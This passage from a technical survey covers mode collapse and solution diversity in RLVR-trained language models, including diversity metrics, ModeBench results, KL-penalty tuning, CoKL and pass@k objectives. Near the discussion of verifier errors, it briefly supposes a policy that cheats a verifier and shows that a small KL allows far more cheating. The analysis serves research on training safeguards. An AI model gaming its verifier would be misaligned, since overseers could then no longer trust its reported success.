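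d'Aliberti and colleagues remove the effect of accuracy with a measure they call pairwise correct-mode diversity (PCMD). It is the probability that two correct responses to the same prompt belong to different solution modes. If $q_c$ is the share of mode $c$, then

$$\text{PCMD} = 1 - \sum_c q_c^2$$

because two independent correct responses both belong to mode $c$ with probability $q_c^2$. Ecologists use the same formula, the Gini–Simpson index, to measure the diversity of species. A more intuitive version is the effective number of modes, $1/(1-\text{PCMD})$, which is the number of equally common modes that would give the same PCMD.

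| Policy on the four-strategy prompt | PCMD | Effective modes | Distinct strategies in 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference proportions | 0.635 | 2.74 | 3.00 |
| Equal shares | 0.750 | 4.00 | 3.60 |
| Coverage with a 1% floor (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.059 | 1.06 | 1.23 |
| Only A | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Trained example (0.72, 0.20, 0.025, 0.005, and 0.05 wrong) | 0.381 | 1.61 | 2.05 |

The reference model also has a PCMD of 0.635 before conditioning on success, because conditioning doesn't change the shares. PCMD therefore shows the loss of diversity in the trained example, which the count of distinct strategies doesn't show.

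To estimate PCMD from samples, count the $n_c$ correct responses in each mode and the $n_+$ correct responses in total, and find the fraction of pairs that differ:

$$\widehat{\text{PCMD}} = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c - 1)}{n_+(n_+ - 1)}$$

With five correct responses that use A, two that use B and one that uses C, this gives 1 − 22/56 = 0.61. Squaring the observed shares instead would give 0.53, which is too low because squaring also pairs each response with itself.

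The estimate requires at least two correct responses per prompt, so prompts that a model rarely solves drop out of the average. Training can change which prompts qualify, and this may account for part of a change in PCMD. d'Aliberti and colleagues required at least 20 qualifying prompts for each model they compared, and repeated some comparisons using only prompts that qualified for both models.

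PCMD measures how even the shares are, not how close they are to the reference. It is highest when the shares are equal, so a policy can score above the success-conditioned reference by moving away from it. PCMD also does not depend on which solution has which share. If a policy reversed the reference proportions and used D half the time and A 5% of the time, its PCMD would still be 0.635.

### Why token entropy can mislead

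Training software usually logs a different quantity, token entropy, which is the model's average uncertainty about the next token. Researchers often treat a fall in it as a sign of collapse. Yu and colleagues show why that is unreliable by splitting the entropy of the whole response $Y$ into parts. For a policy with correct mass $P$,

$$H(Y) = h(P) + (1-P)\,H(Y \mid \text{wrong}) + P\,H(Y \mid \text{correct})$$

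where $h(P)$ is the uncertainty about whether the answer will be correct. The last term splits again, into the entropy of the strategy and the average entropy of the wording within each strategy. Their full version also separates valid from invalid reasoning.

If each strategy on the four-strategy prompt counts as one response, and the 0.60 probability of a wrong answer is split equally among sixty answers, the reference model has an entropy of 3.59 nats. Raising the total probability of a correct answer to 0.95 cuts the entropy by more than half, to 1.49 nats, even though each strategy keeps the same share of the correct probability.

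Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, using six RLVR algorithms. Token entropy did not predict which trained models would be most accurate. One algorithm, GTPO, reduced token entropy almost to zero early in training, yet the 7-billion-parameter model solved 71.0% of problems on the benchmark MATH500, compared with 71.8% for GRPO. In all 12 comparisons, responses with wrong answers had higher token entropy than responses with correct ones. This was also true when comparing responses to the same question, although two of those 12 differences could have been due to chance.

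They also measured how much of its original variety of strategies each model kept, using the exponential of the entropy of the shares. This version of the effective number of modes gives more weight to rare solutions, and for the reference proportions it is 3.13 instead of 2.74. The trained models kept between 83.7% and 99.9% of their starting number. Each was trained for only one pass through 8,000 problems, with one random seed, so this mild loss doesn't show what longer training would do.

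### Splitting the distance into accuracy and shares

If the target is the success-conditioned reference, forward KL measures the distance to it and separates the probability placed on wrong answers from distortion in the relative shares of correct ones. Reverse KL is unsuitable here because, as Dymetman points out, it is infinite for every ordinary language model.

Let the policy have correct mass $P$ and shares $q$, so that $\pi_\theta(y) = P\,q(y)$ for every correct response. The target $p^*$ gives wrong answers zero probability, so only correct responses enter the sum:

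$$\mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = \sum_{y\ \text{correct}} p^*(y)\log\frac{p^*(y)}{P\,q(y)} = -\log P + \mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, q)$$

The term $-\log P$ penalizes incorrect solutions and is zero when the policy is always correct. The remaining divergence compares the target's shares with the policy's and is zero when they match. Kruszewski and colleagues derived a similar split for a broader family of divergences, and Dymetman describes the two parts as a leakage penalty and a shape divergence.

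The trained example has probabilities of 0.72, 0.20, 0.025 and 0.005 for the four strategies and 0.05 for wrong answers. Its correct mass is 0.95, which costs $-\log 0.95 = 0.05$ nats. Dividing by 0.95 gives shares of 0.758, 0.211, 0.026 and 0.005. The divergence between shares is then

$$0.50\log\tfrac{0.50}{0.758} + 0.30\log\tfrac{0.30}{0.211} + 0.15\log\tfrac{0.15}{0.026} + 0.05\log\tfrac{0.05}{0.005} \approx 0.27$$

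The total is 0.32 nats, of which 0.05 comes from wrong answers and 0.27 from distorted shares. The untrained reference has a distance of 0.92 nats, all from wrong answers. Training brought the policy closer to the target overall but distorted its shares, which can't be seen from the total alone.

The total can also be lower for a model that few people would choose. Kruszewski and colleagues give an example with three possible outputs, of which the first and third are correct. The base model gives them probabilities of 0.33, 0.34 and 0.33, so the target is an even split between the two correct outputs. A policy with probabilities of 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10 is right 90% of the time, compared with 66% for the base model. Yet its forward KL is higher, at 0.57 compared with 0.42, and 0.46 of that 0.57 comes from its shares. Whether the greater accuracy is worth the lost variety depends on the use,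 so it's better to report both parts than their sum.

The opposite mistake is to look only at accuracy. In one of Dymetman's examples, the target shares are 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. One policy is correct 93% of the time, and its correct answers have exactly these shares. Another is correct 98% of the time but puts probability 0.88 on the third solution. The forward KL is 0.07 for the first and 0.91 for the second. Total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, ranks them the same way, at 0.07 and 0.54. Total variation never becomes infinite, but it changes little when a rare solution is lost. Removing D from the success-conditioned reference would change it by only 0.05.

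The split works for other targets too. d'Aliberti and colleagues use it with equal shares, which puts the trained example 1.35 nats from the target instead of 0.32. Most of the difference comes from C and D. Their targets are 25% each with equal shares, but 15% and 5% with reference proportions.

### Estimating the distance from samples

To estimate forward KL, draw $N$ responses from the reference model, keep the $n$ that the verifier accepts, and compute the probability of each one under both models:

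$$\widehat{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)\big] - \log\frac{n}{N}$$

The last term is needed because the target is the reference divided by its correct mass $Z$, which the acceptance rate $n/N$ estimates. For the trained example, 1,000 reference samples would typically include 400 correct ones: 200 using A, 120 using B, 60 using C and 20 using D. The average difference in log probability is −0.59 and $-\log 0.4$ is 0.92. Adding the unrounded values again gives 0.32. Sampling the trained policy separately gives an estimate of $P$, and subtracting $-\log P$ leaves the part due to shares.

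Comparing two trained policies is easier, because the reference probabilities and the acceptance rate are the same for both. The policy that gives the filtered samples a higher average log probability is closer to the target. This test requires the models' full distributions, because decoding settings that exclude unlikely tokens can set a correct response's probability to zero, which makes forward KL infinite.

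With real responses, the estimate includes differences in wording as well as strategy. The divergence between token sequences equals the divergence between strategies plus the average divergence in wording within each strategy. For answers hundreds of tokens long, the wording part may be much larger than the strategy part. To compare strategies alone, one can sort correct samples from both models by strategy and compare the frequencies, which again requires a grouping rule.

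The method fails on hard prompts. If the reference solves a problem once in a thousand tries, a thousand samples contain no correct response 37% of the time. A strategy that makes up 5% of the correct responses appears about once in 20,000 samples. Excluding prompts with no correct samples would bias the average toward easy problems, although alternative solutions matter most on hard ones.

Rare strategies make the divergence hard to estimate even when some correct samples are available. Suppose the policy has reduced D's share to one in a million. D then contributes 0.54 nats to the divergence, but 36% of filtered sets of 20 responses contain no D. Estimates from those sets are far too low, and the error can't be detected from the estimates themselves.

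Sampling from the trained policy finds correct answers more often than sampling from the reference. Kruszewski and colleagues describe how to estimate $Z$ from these samples by giving each correct response a weight of $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$. The average is right in theory if the policy can still produce everything the reference can. In practice, a solution that the policy now rarely produces is unlikely to appear in the sample, so the estimate is least reliable when the policy has collapsed severely.

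### What ModeBench measures

Collapse is easiest to measure on problems with many known solutions and a program that can tell them apart. d'Aliberti and colleagues built ModeBench, a benchmark of such problems with five kinds of task. Each kind has 384 training problems and 128 test problems per difficulty level. The last column gives the average number of known solutions per problem in the easiest test set, with the range in brackets.

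| Task | What the model must do | When two answers count as the same | Known solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph coloring | Complete a coloring in which no connected points match | They assign the same colors | 6.3 (4–12) |
| Countdown | Reach a target using each given number once | They make the same calculation, ignoring the order of terms | 4.5 (2–8) |
| Python factors | Write a function that returns a divisor of each of four numbers, other than 1 and the number itself | The functions return the same four divisors | 229 (16–1,512) |
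| MathIR | Choose operations that solve a linear equation | They pass through the same intermediate equations | 5 |
| PantryPlan | Choose ingredients that meet nutritional limits | They use the same set of ingredients | 18.2 (8–40) |

The models answer in a short fixed format, so the benchmark measures variety in their answers rather than in their reasoning. It has five difficulty levels, and the higher ones suit larger models. Level 3, for example, is about as hard for a 3-billion-parameter model as Level 1 is for a half-billion-parameter model. The levels were matched on accuracy, and diversity was not used to choose them.

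The losses described earlier for Qwen2.5-3B in 14 of 15 comparisons were falls in PCMD on the easiest level of ModeBench, averaged over five training runs. The most striking fall was on Python, where the number of problems solved in more than one way dropped from 73 to as few as 22. Smaller models can lose even more. With GRPO and Dr. GRPO, average PCMD fell by about 99% for Qwen2.5-0.5B and by 51–65% for the two larger models, Falcon3-1B and Qwen2.5-3B.

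On the Python task, Qwen2.5-0.5B initially gave an average of 7.99 different texts in eight responses to a prompt. After training with Dr. GRPO, all eight responses to a prompt were identical in each of the five runs. Small evaluation samples do not explain the collapse, because PCMD also fell when it was measured on 64 new responses per prompt on graph coloring and PantryPlan. It was lower after Dr. GRPO training than before it in all 30 comparisons.

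They also tested seven leading models available in September 2026, without training them. On problems from the first three levels, the average PCMD ranged from 0.14 for Claude Opus 5 to 0.32 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, or about 1.17 to 1.47 effective modes. These mode counts come from converting the average PCMD. Converting each problem's PCMD first and then averaging would give higher counts if diversity varies between problems.

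More sampling recovers only some of the missing solutions. The researchers asked GPT-5.6 Sol each of 480 problems 512 times:

| Task | Distinct correct solutions in 512 samples (Levels 1, 2 and 3) | Known solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Graph coloring | 2.5, 2.6, 1.7 | About 6 at Level 1 |
| MathIR | 1.9, 1.0, 1.0 | At least 5 |
| Python factors | 3.8, 1.4, 1.3 | About 222, 336 and 355 |
| PantryPlan | Between 4.9 and 6.9 | About 16–17 |

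Going from 256 to 512 samples added 0.6 to 0.7 solutions per problem on PantryPlan and almost none on the harder MathIR levels.

Some of this concentration comes from the prompts. The standard MathIR prompt includes guidance about the order of operations. Removing that guidance at Level 2 raised the expected number of distinct solutions in eight correct answers by 0.79 for GPT-5.4 and 0.87 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But for small models trained with RLVR, PCMD on MathIR stayed at zero with either wording.

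The seven leading models do not all favor the same solutions. In each of the 21 possible pairs, four answers from each model together contained 0.12 to 0.27 more distinct solutions per problem than eight answers from a single model, averaged over the two. So at least some of the solutions that one model rarely gives are more likely to come from another.

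## Keeping a KL penalty and setting its strength

A KL penalty toward the reference model is the natural first method to try, because most RLVR software already includes one and it needs no rule for grouping solutions. In theory, the best policy under the penalty keeps the correct solutions in the same proportions to one another as in the reference model. Trained models often end up far from that policy, especially when the penalty is weak.

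### The best policy under the penalty

For one prompt, the penalized objective is

$$J_\beta(\pi) = P - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $P$ is the policy's correct mass. To find the policy that maximizes it, define

$$p_\beta(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{v(y)/\beta}}{N_\beta}, \qquad N_\beta = (1-Z) + Z\,e^{1/\beta}$$

where $Z$ is the reference's correct mass and $N_\beta$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting $p_\beta$ into the definition of KL gives

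$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p_\beta) = \log N_\beta - \frac{J_\beta(\pi)}{\beta}$$

Since $N_\beta$ does not depend on the policy, maximizing the objective is the same as minimizing the reverse KL to $p_\beta$, so the best policy is $p_\beta$.

This policy multiplies the reference probability of every correct response by $e^{1/\beta}$ before normalizing. The ratios between correct responses therefore match the reference exactly, whatever the value of $\beta$. A smaller $\beta$ only moves more probability from wrong answers to correct ones. Dymetman proves that the forward KL from the success-conditioned reference to $p_\beta$ is

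$$\mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p_\beta) = \log\!\Big(1 + \tfrac{1-Z}{Z}\,e^{-1/\beta}\Big)$$

which goes to zero as $\beta$ does. At $\beta = 0$ the penalty disappears, and all always-correct policies score the same again.

A smaller $\beta$ also weakens the incentive to keep the reference proportions. Consider two policies for the four-strategy prompt, both correct 95% of the time. One keeps the reference proportions and has a KL of 0.70 nats from the reference. The other is the trained example from the previous section, with a KL of 0.87 nats. The first scores higher by $0.17\beta$, which is 0.05 when $\beta = 0.30$ but only 0.002 when $\beta = 0.01$.

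### Choosing β from a target accuracy

The penalty's optimum multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. Solving for the $\beta$ that gives a target correct mass $P$ yields

$$\beta = \frac{1}{\log\frac{P}{1-P} - \log\frac{Z}{1-Z}}$$

On the four-strategy prompt, raising the probability of a correct solution from 0.40 to 0.95 raises the odds from 0.67 to 19, a factor of 28.5. The logarithm of 28.5 is 3.35, so $\beta$ is 1/3.35, or about 0.30. Strategies A, B, C and D then have probabilities of 0.475, 0.285, 0.143 and 0.048, which are still 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of the total probability of a correct solution.

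The same $\beta$ has very different effects on weak and strong reference models:

| Reference's correct mass | Correct mass at β = 0.30 | β needed for a correct mass of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.19 |
| 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| 0.90 | 0.996 | 1.34 |

Dymetman therefore recommends choosing a target accuracy instead of a value of $\beta$. One can estimate $Z$ by running the verifier on a batch of reference samples, then compute $\beta$ from the formula. Two experiments that use the same $\beta$ with different reference models have different target accuracies, which makes their results hard to compare.

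The same problem arises within a single training run, because the reference solves some prompts far more often than others. With one $\beta$ for all prompts, the target accuracy varies from prompt to prompt. A $\beta$ of 0.30 leaves almost no wrong answers on easy prompts but allows little improvement on hard ones. Setting $\beta$ separately for each prompt would remove the mismatch, but it requires estimating $Z$ for prompts that the reference may not solve once in a thousand tries.

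### Why trained models miss the optimum

The derivation assumes that the policy can be any distribution over responses, but a language model can represent only some of them. Dymetman cites proofs that, for some reference models and simple verifiers, no model that generates one token at a time can match the success-conditioned reference. Memorizing one correct answer is much easier because the model only has to make the right token very likely at each position, whereas matching the whole distribution requires the right probabilities wherever solutions branch.

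When the optimum is out of reach, training has to trade accuracy against closeness to the reference. The difference between two policies' scores is

$$J_\beta(\pi') - J_\beta(\pi) = (P' - P) - \beta\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\big]$$

When $\beta$ is small enough, any gain in accuracy outweighs any loss of diversity. In Dymetman's earlier example, the policy with the target shares is correct 93% of the time and has a KL divergence of 0.44 nats from the reference. The policy that favors a single solution is correct 98% of the time and has a divergence of 1.22 nats. The second policy therefore scores higher whenever $\beta$ is below about 0.064.

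Dymetman also trained a policy small enough for exact calculation. Each response has three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, so there are 27 possible sequences. The nine sequences whose first and last tokens match are correct. The reference model assigns them a total probability of about 0.35. The policy is a bigram model, in which each token depends only on the one before it, so the last token cannot depend directly on the first.

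| β | Entropy (nats) | Most likely sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 (37%), with the rest spread over about 19 sequences |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 000 (99.3%) |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

Across the full range of penalties, entropy fell from about 3.1 to 0.04, compared with 2.0 for the success-conditioned reference. The total variation distance to that reference ended at 0.67, although a bigram policy can reach 0.37. The forward KL ended at 6.3, compared with an achievable 1.0. Eight randomly generated reference models showed the same overall pattern.

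These comparisons make the penalty look somewhat worse than it is, because the closest bigram policies are not very accurate. The one with the lowest forward KL is correct only 39% of the time. A bigram policy that is always correct can produce at most three of the nine correct sequences, because each middle token must determine the outer tokens.

But the limits of the bigram model don't explain why the policy dropped from three sequences to one at small $\beta$. Gradient ascent settled on that policy even though the model could represent a better one, which writes 000, 111 and 222 in the reference's proportions. This better policy is always correct, and its KL from the reference, calculated from Dymetman's figures, is about 1.7 nats, compared with 2.2 for a policy that always writes 000. It therefore scores higher at every $\beta$, and its total variation distance to the target is about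 0.49 instead of 0.67.

Dymetman found the same failure in a policy that could represent the target exactly. With a small $\beta$, gradient ascent from the reference model still collapsed. The softmax model from the discussion of ordinary reward training suggests why. With the penalty included, each logit's gradient is

$$\frac{\partial J_\beta}{\partial z_i} = \pi_i\Big[\,v_i - P - \beta\Big(\log\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_{\text{ref},i}} - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)\Big]$$

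At the start of training, the policy equals the reference, so the logarithm and the KL are both zero and the penalty has no effect. A pulls ahead of D as it would without a penalty. By the time the penalty matters, D may be rare, and the factor $\pi_i$ then shrinks the gradient that would restore it. For example, if D's probability has fallen to 0.0004 and A has nearly all the rest, the gradient on D's logit with $\beta = 0.1$ is about 0.0002, compared with 0.012 on the first step of training. Training from samples makes recovery even harder, because most groups contain no D.

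Dymetman substantially reduced the collapse by training with a moderate $\beta$ first and starting the small-$\beta$ run from the result. Sinha and colleagues argue that a KL penalty merely opposes the pressure toward collapse and needs careful tuning. That is a fair description of the training path, but not of the optimum, where the probability ratios between correct solutions match those of the reference model at every $\beta$.

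### Penalty strengths tested on language models

d'Aliberti and colleagues added a KL penalty to Dr. GRPO and trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on the easiest level of ModeBench, with six values of $\beta$ from 0.001 to 0.3. They compared the results with their own method, replay, which keeps training on stored examples of each solution mode. On average over the three tasks where they could measure the initial model's diversity, a penalty strong enough to match replay's diversity gave lower accuracy. The penalty nevertheless won on two tasks, Python factors and PantryPlan.

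| Task and method | PCMD | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| PantryPlan, KL penalty with β = 0.3 | 0.931 | 82.5% |
| PantryPlan, replay | 0.557 | 79.7% |
| MathIR, KL penalty with β = 0.3 | 0.099 | 20.7% |
| MathIR, replay | 0.039 | 81.6% |

PantryPlan suits the penalty because the reference model was already diverse there, with a PCMD of 0.91. On MathIR, the penalty preserved more diversity than replay but severely limited accuracy. The formula for $\beta$ may explain this. If the reference model solves a prompt once in a thousand tries, the optimal policy at $\beta = 0.3$ puts a probability of only 0.027 on correct solutions, which gives a pass@8 of 20%. On graph coloring, replay combined accuracy and diversity better than the penalty at every strength tested.

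The scores on PantryPlan are consistent with the theory, but PCMD alone cannot confirm that the penalty kept the reference's proportions.

The trade-off also appears in mathematics. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) trained three models with and without a KL penalty and averaged their scores over five benchmarks. Each cell below gives pass@1, then pass@k, where $k$ is 256 for the three contest benchmarks and 16 for the other two.

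| Model | Reference | GRPO | GRPO with KL penalty | Anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.4%, 71.9% | 42.7%, 70.6% | 37.8%, 72.9% | 43.6%, 73.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.7%, 77.0% | 48.7%, 76.6% | 44.5%, 75.1% | 50.7%, 78.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 18.8%, 55.1% | 25.1%, 43.8% | 22.0%, 47.0% | 25.5%, 47.1% |

The penalty lowered pass@1 by three to five percentage points on every model. It raised pass@k on two of the models and lowered it on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, although that drop depends on three problems from AIME 2025. On that model, applying the penalty only to wrong responses recovered about half of the lost pass@1 but did not improve pass@k.

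Wang and colleagues say accuracy is lost because KL holds the policy to the reference's whole distribution, including its errors. Their alternative, anchoring, applies only when a response is wrong. At each position, it raises the combined probability of the reference's eight most likely tokens, excluding the one the response used. They chose eight because, in a test on worked solutions to 1,000 problems, the next token was the reference's most likely token 83.8% of the time and among its top eight 97.5% of the time.

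Anchoring had the highest average on both measures for all three models, though its pass@k on the Llama model was still eight points below the reference's. It also isn't designed to match the reference's proportions. It pushes each token up in proportion to the token's current probability, so rare tokens get only a small push.

### Penalizing only changes among correct responses

An ordinary KL penalty also discourages the very change that training is for, moving probability from wrong answers to correct ones. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) removes this conflict with a method called CoKL. It splits the full KL into three parts: the change in correct mass, the change in shares among correct responses, and the change in shares among wrong ones. CoKL penalizes only the second:

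$$J_{\text{CoKL}}(\pi) = P - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, q)$$

where $q$ is the policy's distribution over correct responses. For every positive $\beta$, the optimum is the success-conditioned reference itself, with a correct mass of 1. By contrast, an ordinary penalty always leaves some probability on wrong answers.

To apply the penalty, one first samples responses from the reference model, before training, and stores the correct ones. Each update then raises the probability of stored responses and lowers the probability of correct responses the policy has just produced. If the policy's correct responses have the same distribution as the stored ones, the two effects cancel on average.

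CoKL also pulls harder on rare solutions than the ordinary penalty does. In the softmax model, its pull on a correct solution's logit is $\beta$ times the difference between the target share and the current share. If D has almost disappeared, its logit rises at a rate of $0.05\beta$, or 0.005 when $\beta = 0.1$. That is more than twenty times the pull from the ordinary penalty in the earlier example. The policy does not have to rediscover D, because the stored responses supply it. However, the penalty does not apply to prompts with no correct reference samples.

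The researchers first tested CoKL on a small network choosing among a fixed set of actions, several of them correct. They compared penalties at similar final accuracy, about 96%, and averaged the results over five random seeds. In 64 samples, the network trained with CoKL found more of the correct actions than networks trained with the other penalties, and its action shares stayed closer to the reference model's.

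With language models, they tested for a different benefit, less forgetting of mathematics when a model is later trained on general chat. On their scale, the model scores 100 before chat training and 0 after chat training without a penalty.

| Penalty during chat training | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reverse KL | 68 | 26 | −340 |
| Reverse KL on correct responses only | 48 | 5 | 4 |
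| Training on stored correct responses | 74 | 73 | 43 |
| CoKL | 72 | 75 | 46 |

A negative score means the model forgot more than it did with no penalty. CoKL retained about as much mathematics as training on the stored responses, and with the two smaller models it scored somewhat higher on chat. The direction of the KL mattered much more than the restriction to correct responses. None of these tests measured the number of distinct solutions, so the evidence that CoKL preserves them comes from the small network.

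A penalty on changing the relative probabilities of accepted responses also helps preserve responses that the verifier accepts by mistake, as the reference proportions do. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) examines a penalty for moving the probability ratio of two accepted responses away from the reference ratio. The penalty has no effect when the ratios match, even if one of the responses is wrong.

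The same paper points out that an ordinary KL penalty limits how far the policy moves, but not in which direction. Suppose the reference cheats on 0.1% of responses. At the optimum for the four-strategy prompt with $\beta = 0.30$, the policy would cheat on 0.24%. The KL at that optimum is 0.70 nats, and a different policy with the same KL could cheat 17% of the time. A small measured KL therefore does not show that the policy has kept the reference's proportions.

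### How software computes the penalty

Nobody can sum over every possible response, so training software estimates the KL from the policy's own samples. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared two common estimators. For each token, let $r$ be the reference's probability divided by the policy's. The estimators are

$$K_1 = -\log r, \qquad K_3 = r - 1 - \log r$$

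Both have the right average, since $r$ averages 1 over the policy's samples, but they can give the wrong gradient. Changing the policy changes both the estimate for each sample and which samples appear. Adding the estimate to the loss accounts only for the first effect, while subtracting it from the reward accounts only for the second.

| Estimator and placement | Gradient | Result in their main training runs |
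|---|---|---|
| $K_1$ in the reward | Correct on average | Stable, most accurate |
| $K_1$ in the loss | Zero on average | Often unstable |
| $K_3$ in the reward | Biased | Accuracy broke down |
| $K_3$ in the loss | Biased, but equal to a forward KL at each token | Stable, less accurate |

GRPO normally puts $K_3$ in the loss. The average gradient at one token is then $-\sum \pi_\theta\, r\, \nabla\log\pi_\theta$. Since $\pi_\theta\, r = \pi_{\text{ref}}$, this is the gradient of the forward KL from the reference to the policy, whereas the formula for $\beta$ assumes the reverse KL.

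For a response of one token, the optimum under a forward-KL penalty also keeps the reference's ratios but gives a different accuracy. On the four-strategy prompt, $\beta = 0.30$ gives a correct mass of 0.84 instead of 0.95, and reaching 0.95 requires a $\beta$ of about 0.086. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which is 0.22 at a correct mass of 0.95. This makes the reward gradient 4.6 times as large, so $\beta$ has to rise to about 0.40. Longer responses have no simple formula, because the penalty applies token by token to text that the policy has written. With standard GRPO, it is therefore safer to try several values of $\beta$ and measure the resulting accuracy and strategy shares.

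Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems. With $\beta = 0.05$, putting $K_1$ in the reward instead of $K_3$ in the loss gave Qwen average relative gains of 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions. Llama's gains were 16% and 4%. They measured only accuracy, so they did not test whether putting $K_1$ in the reward also preserves a greater variety of correct solutions.

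They also found that a penalty can keep training stable, a benefit separate from preserving diversity. Large training runs often save time by training the policy on responses that an older version of it wrote. In their tests of this setup, training became unstable without a penalty but remained stable with either $K_1$ in the reward or $K_3$ in the loss.

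## Optimizing pass@k directly

A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves, but the reward still scores one response at a time. Someone who plans to draw several responses and keep any correct one could train on pass@k directly. With an ordinary verifier, pass@k depends only on a prompt's correct mass, so it can't reward one way of dividing that mass over another. It affects collapse indirectly, by changing which prompts training focuses on. Researchers often expect pass@k training to produce variety, however. *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (Chen, Qin et al., 2025) argues that a smart policy would spread its $k$ attempts over different parts of the solution space.

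### The pass@k gradient

For one prompt with correct mass $P$, pass@k is $1-(1-P)^k$, and the chain rule gives

$$\nabla\,\text{pass@}k = k(1-P)^{k-1}\,\nabla P$$

This is the ordinary gradient multiplied by a weight. The factor $(1-P)^{k-1}$ is the probability that the other $k-1$ attempts all fail, which is the only case where one more correct response changes the outcome.

For $k=8$, the weight is about 6.9 for a prompt the model solves 2% of the time and about 0.06 for one it solves half the time, so the first prompt counts 111 times as much as the second. The weight is above 1, its value in ordinary training, only for prompts the model solves less than about 26% of the time.

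All responses to a prompt have the same weight, so in the softmax model the policy follows the same path as in ordinary training. On the four-strategy prompt, when the total probability of correct responses reaches 0.90, strategy A still accounts for 92% of it.

But pass@k training may never get that far. If both methods use the same learning rate, pass@8 training has reached a correct mass of only 0.48 when ordinary training reaches 0.90, and A's share is 56% instead of 92%. The pass@8 policy already succeeds within eight attempts 99% of the time, so the objective has little left to gain from this prompt. *RSPO* (Zhang, Gao et al., 2025) describes the benefit as a saving in opportunity cost, because probability added to one response has to come from others.

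In effect, pass@k training stops early on each prompt once the model solves it fairly often. This preserves the shares only if the run is short enough, since a longer run keeps moving the model toward A.

### When a hidden checker makes variety pay

Pass@k does reward variety if the policy can't tell which solution the verifier will accept. Suppose a checker accepts only A on 60% of prompts and only B on the other 40%, and nothing in the prompt shows which. A policy that uses A with probability $a$ and B otherwise has

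$$\text{pass@}1 = 0.6a + 0.4(1-a), \qquad \text{pass@}2 = 0.6\big[1-(1-a)^2\big] + 0.4\big[1-a^2\big]$$

Pass@1 is highest when the policy always uses A, which succeeds 60% of the time. A second attempt with the same answer adds nothing, so this policy's pass@2 is also 60%. The best policy for pass@2 uses A in 60% of attempts, which raises pass@2 to 76%.

The prompt weights explain the difference. If the policy uses A 90% of the time, its success rate is 0.9 on prompts that accept A and 0.1 on prompts that accept B. For $k=2$, the weights are 0.2 and 1.8, so the B prompts have more influence even though there are fewer of them. The two groups' influence balances when the policy uses A 60% of the time. As $k$ grows, the best policy gets closer to using A and B equally, and for $k=8$ it uses A 51% of the time.

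*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) credits earlier work by Koyamada, Parmas and colleagues with showing that the best policy for this kind of objective is random when the reward is uncertain. *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) developed the idea further. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2019) had similarly proved that rewarding entropy gives optimal policies for certain problems in which the reward function varies.

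Ambiguous database questions fit this description when the verifier accepts only one reading. Problems that look alike but need different strategies also fit, because a model that can't tell them apart gains from trying more than one. But the resulting shares depend on the verifier and $k$, not on the reference model. If the verifier always accepts or rejects two versions of A together, pass@k does not reward keeping both.

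### Estimating the gradient from samples

The simplest estimator draws $k$ responses and gives all of them a reward of 1 if any is correct. It is unbiased, but Zhang, Gao and colleagues point out that wrong responses "hitchhike" on a correct one in the same group, receiving the same reward. The estimate also gets noisier as $k$ grows.

Tang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, reduce the noise by crediting each response only with what it adds to the group:

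$$A_i = \max(r_1,\dots,r_k) - \max_{j \neq i} r_j$$

A correct response gets an advantage of 1 if it is the only correct one. If two or more are correct, every advantage is zero, because removing any one of them would still leave a success. With $k=8$ and a success rate of 50%, only 3% of groups contain a nonzero advantage.

They also tried subtracting the group's average advantage, which lowers the noise further but introduces a bias. The resulting objective is the average success of the groups formed by leaving out one response. Each of those groups contains $k-1$ independent samples, so with $k=8$ this method optimizes pass@7 without bias.

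Walder and Karkhanis remove the restriction that the number of samples must equal $k$. Their method, PKPO, draws $n \geq k$ responses and averages over every subset of $k$. In its basic form, a correct response receives a reward of $k/n$, and a wrong one receives $k/n$ times the estimated chance that $k-1$ of the other responses include a success. A second form subtracts the success each subset would have without the response in question. This extends the estimator of Tang and colleagues to larger samples. For right-or-wrong rewards, the estimator in *RSPO* is equivalent to this second form.

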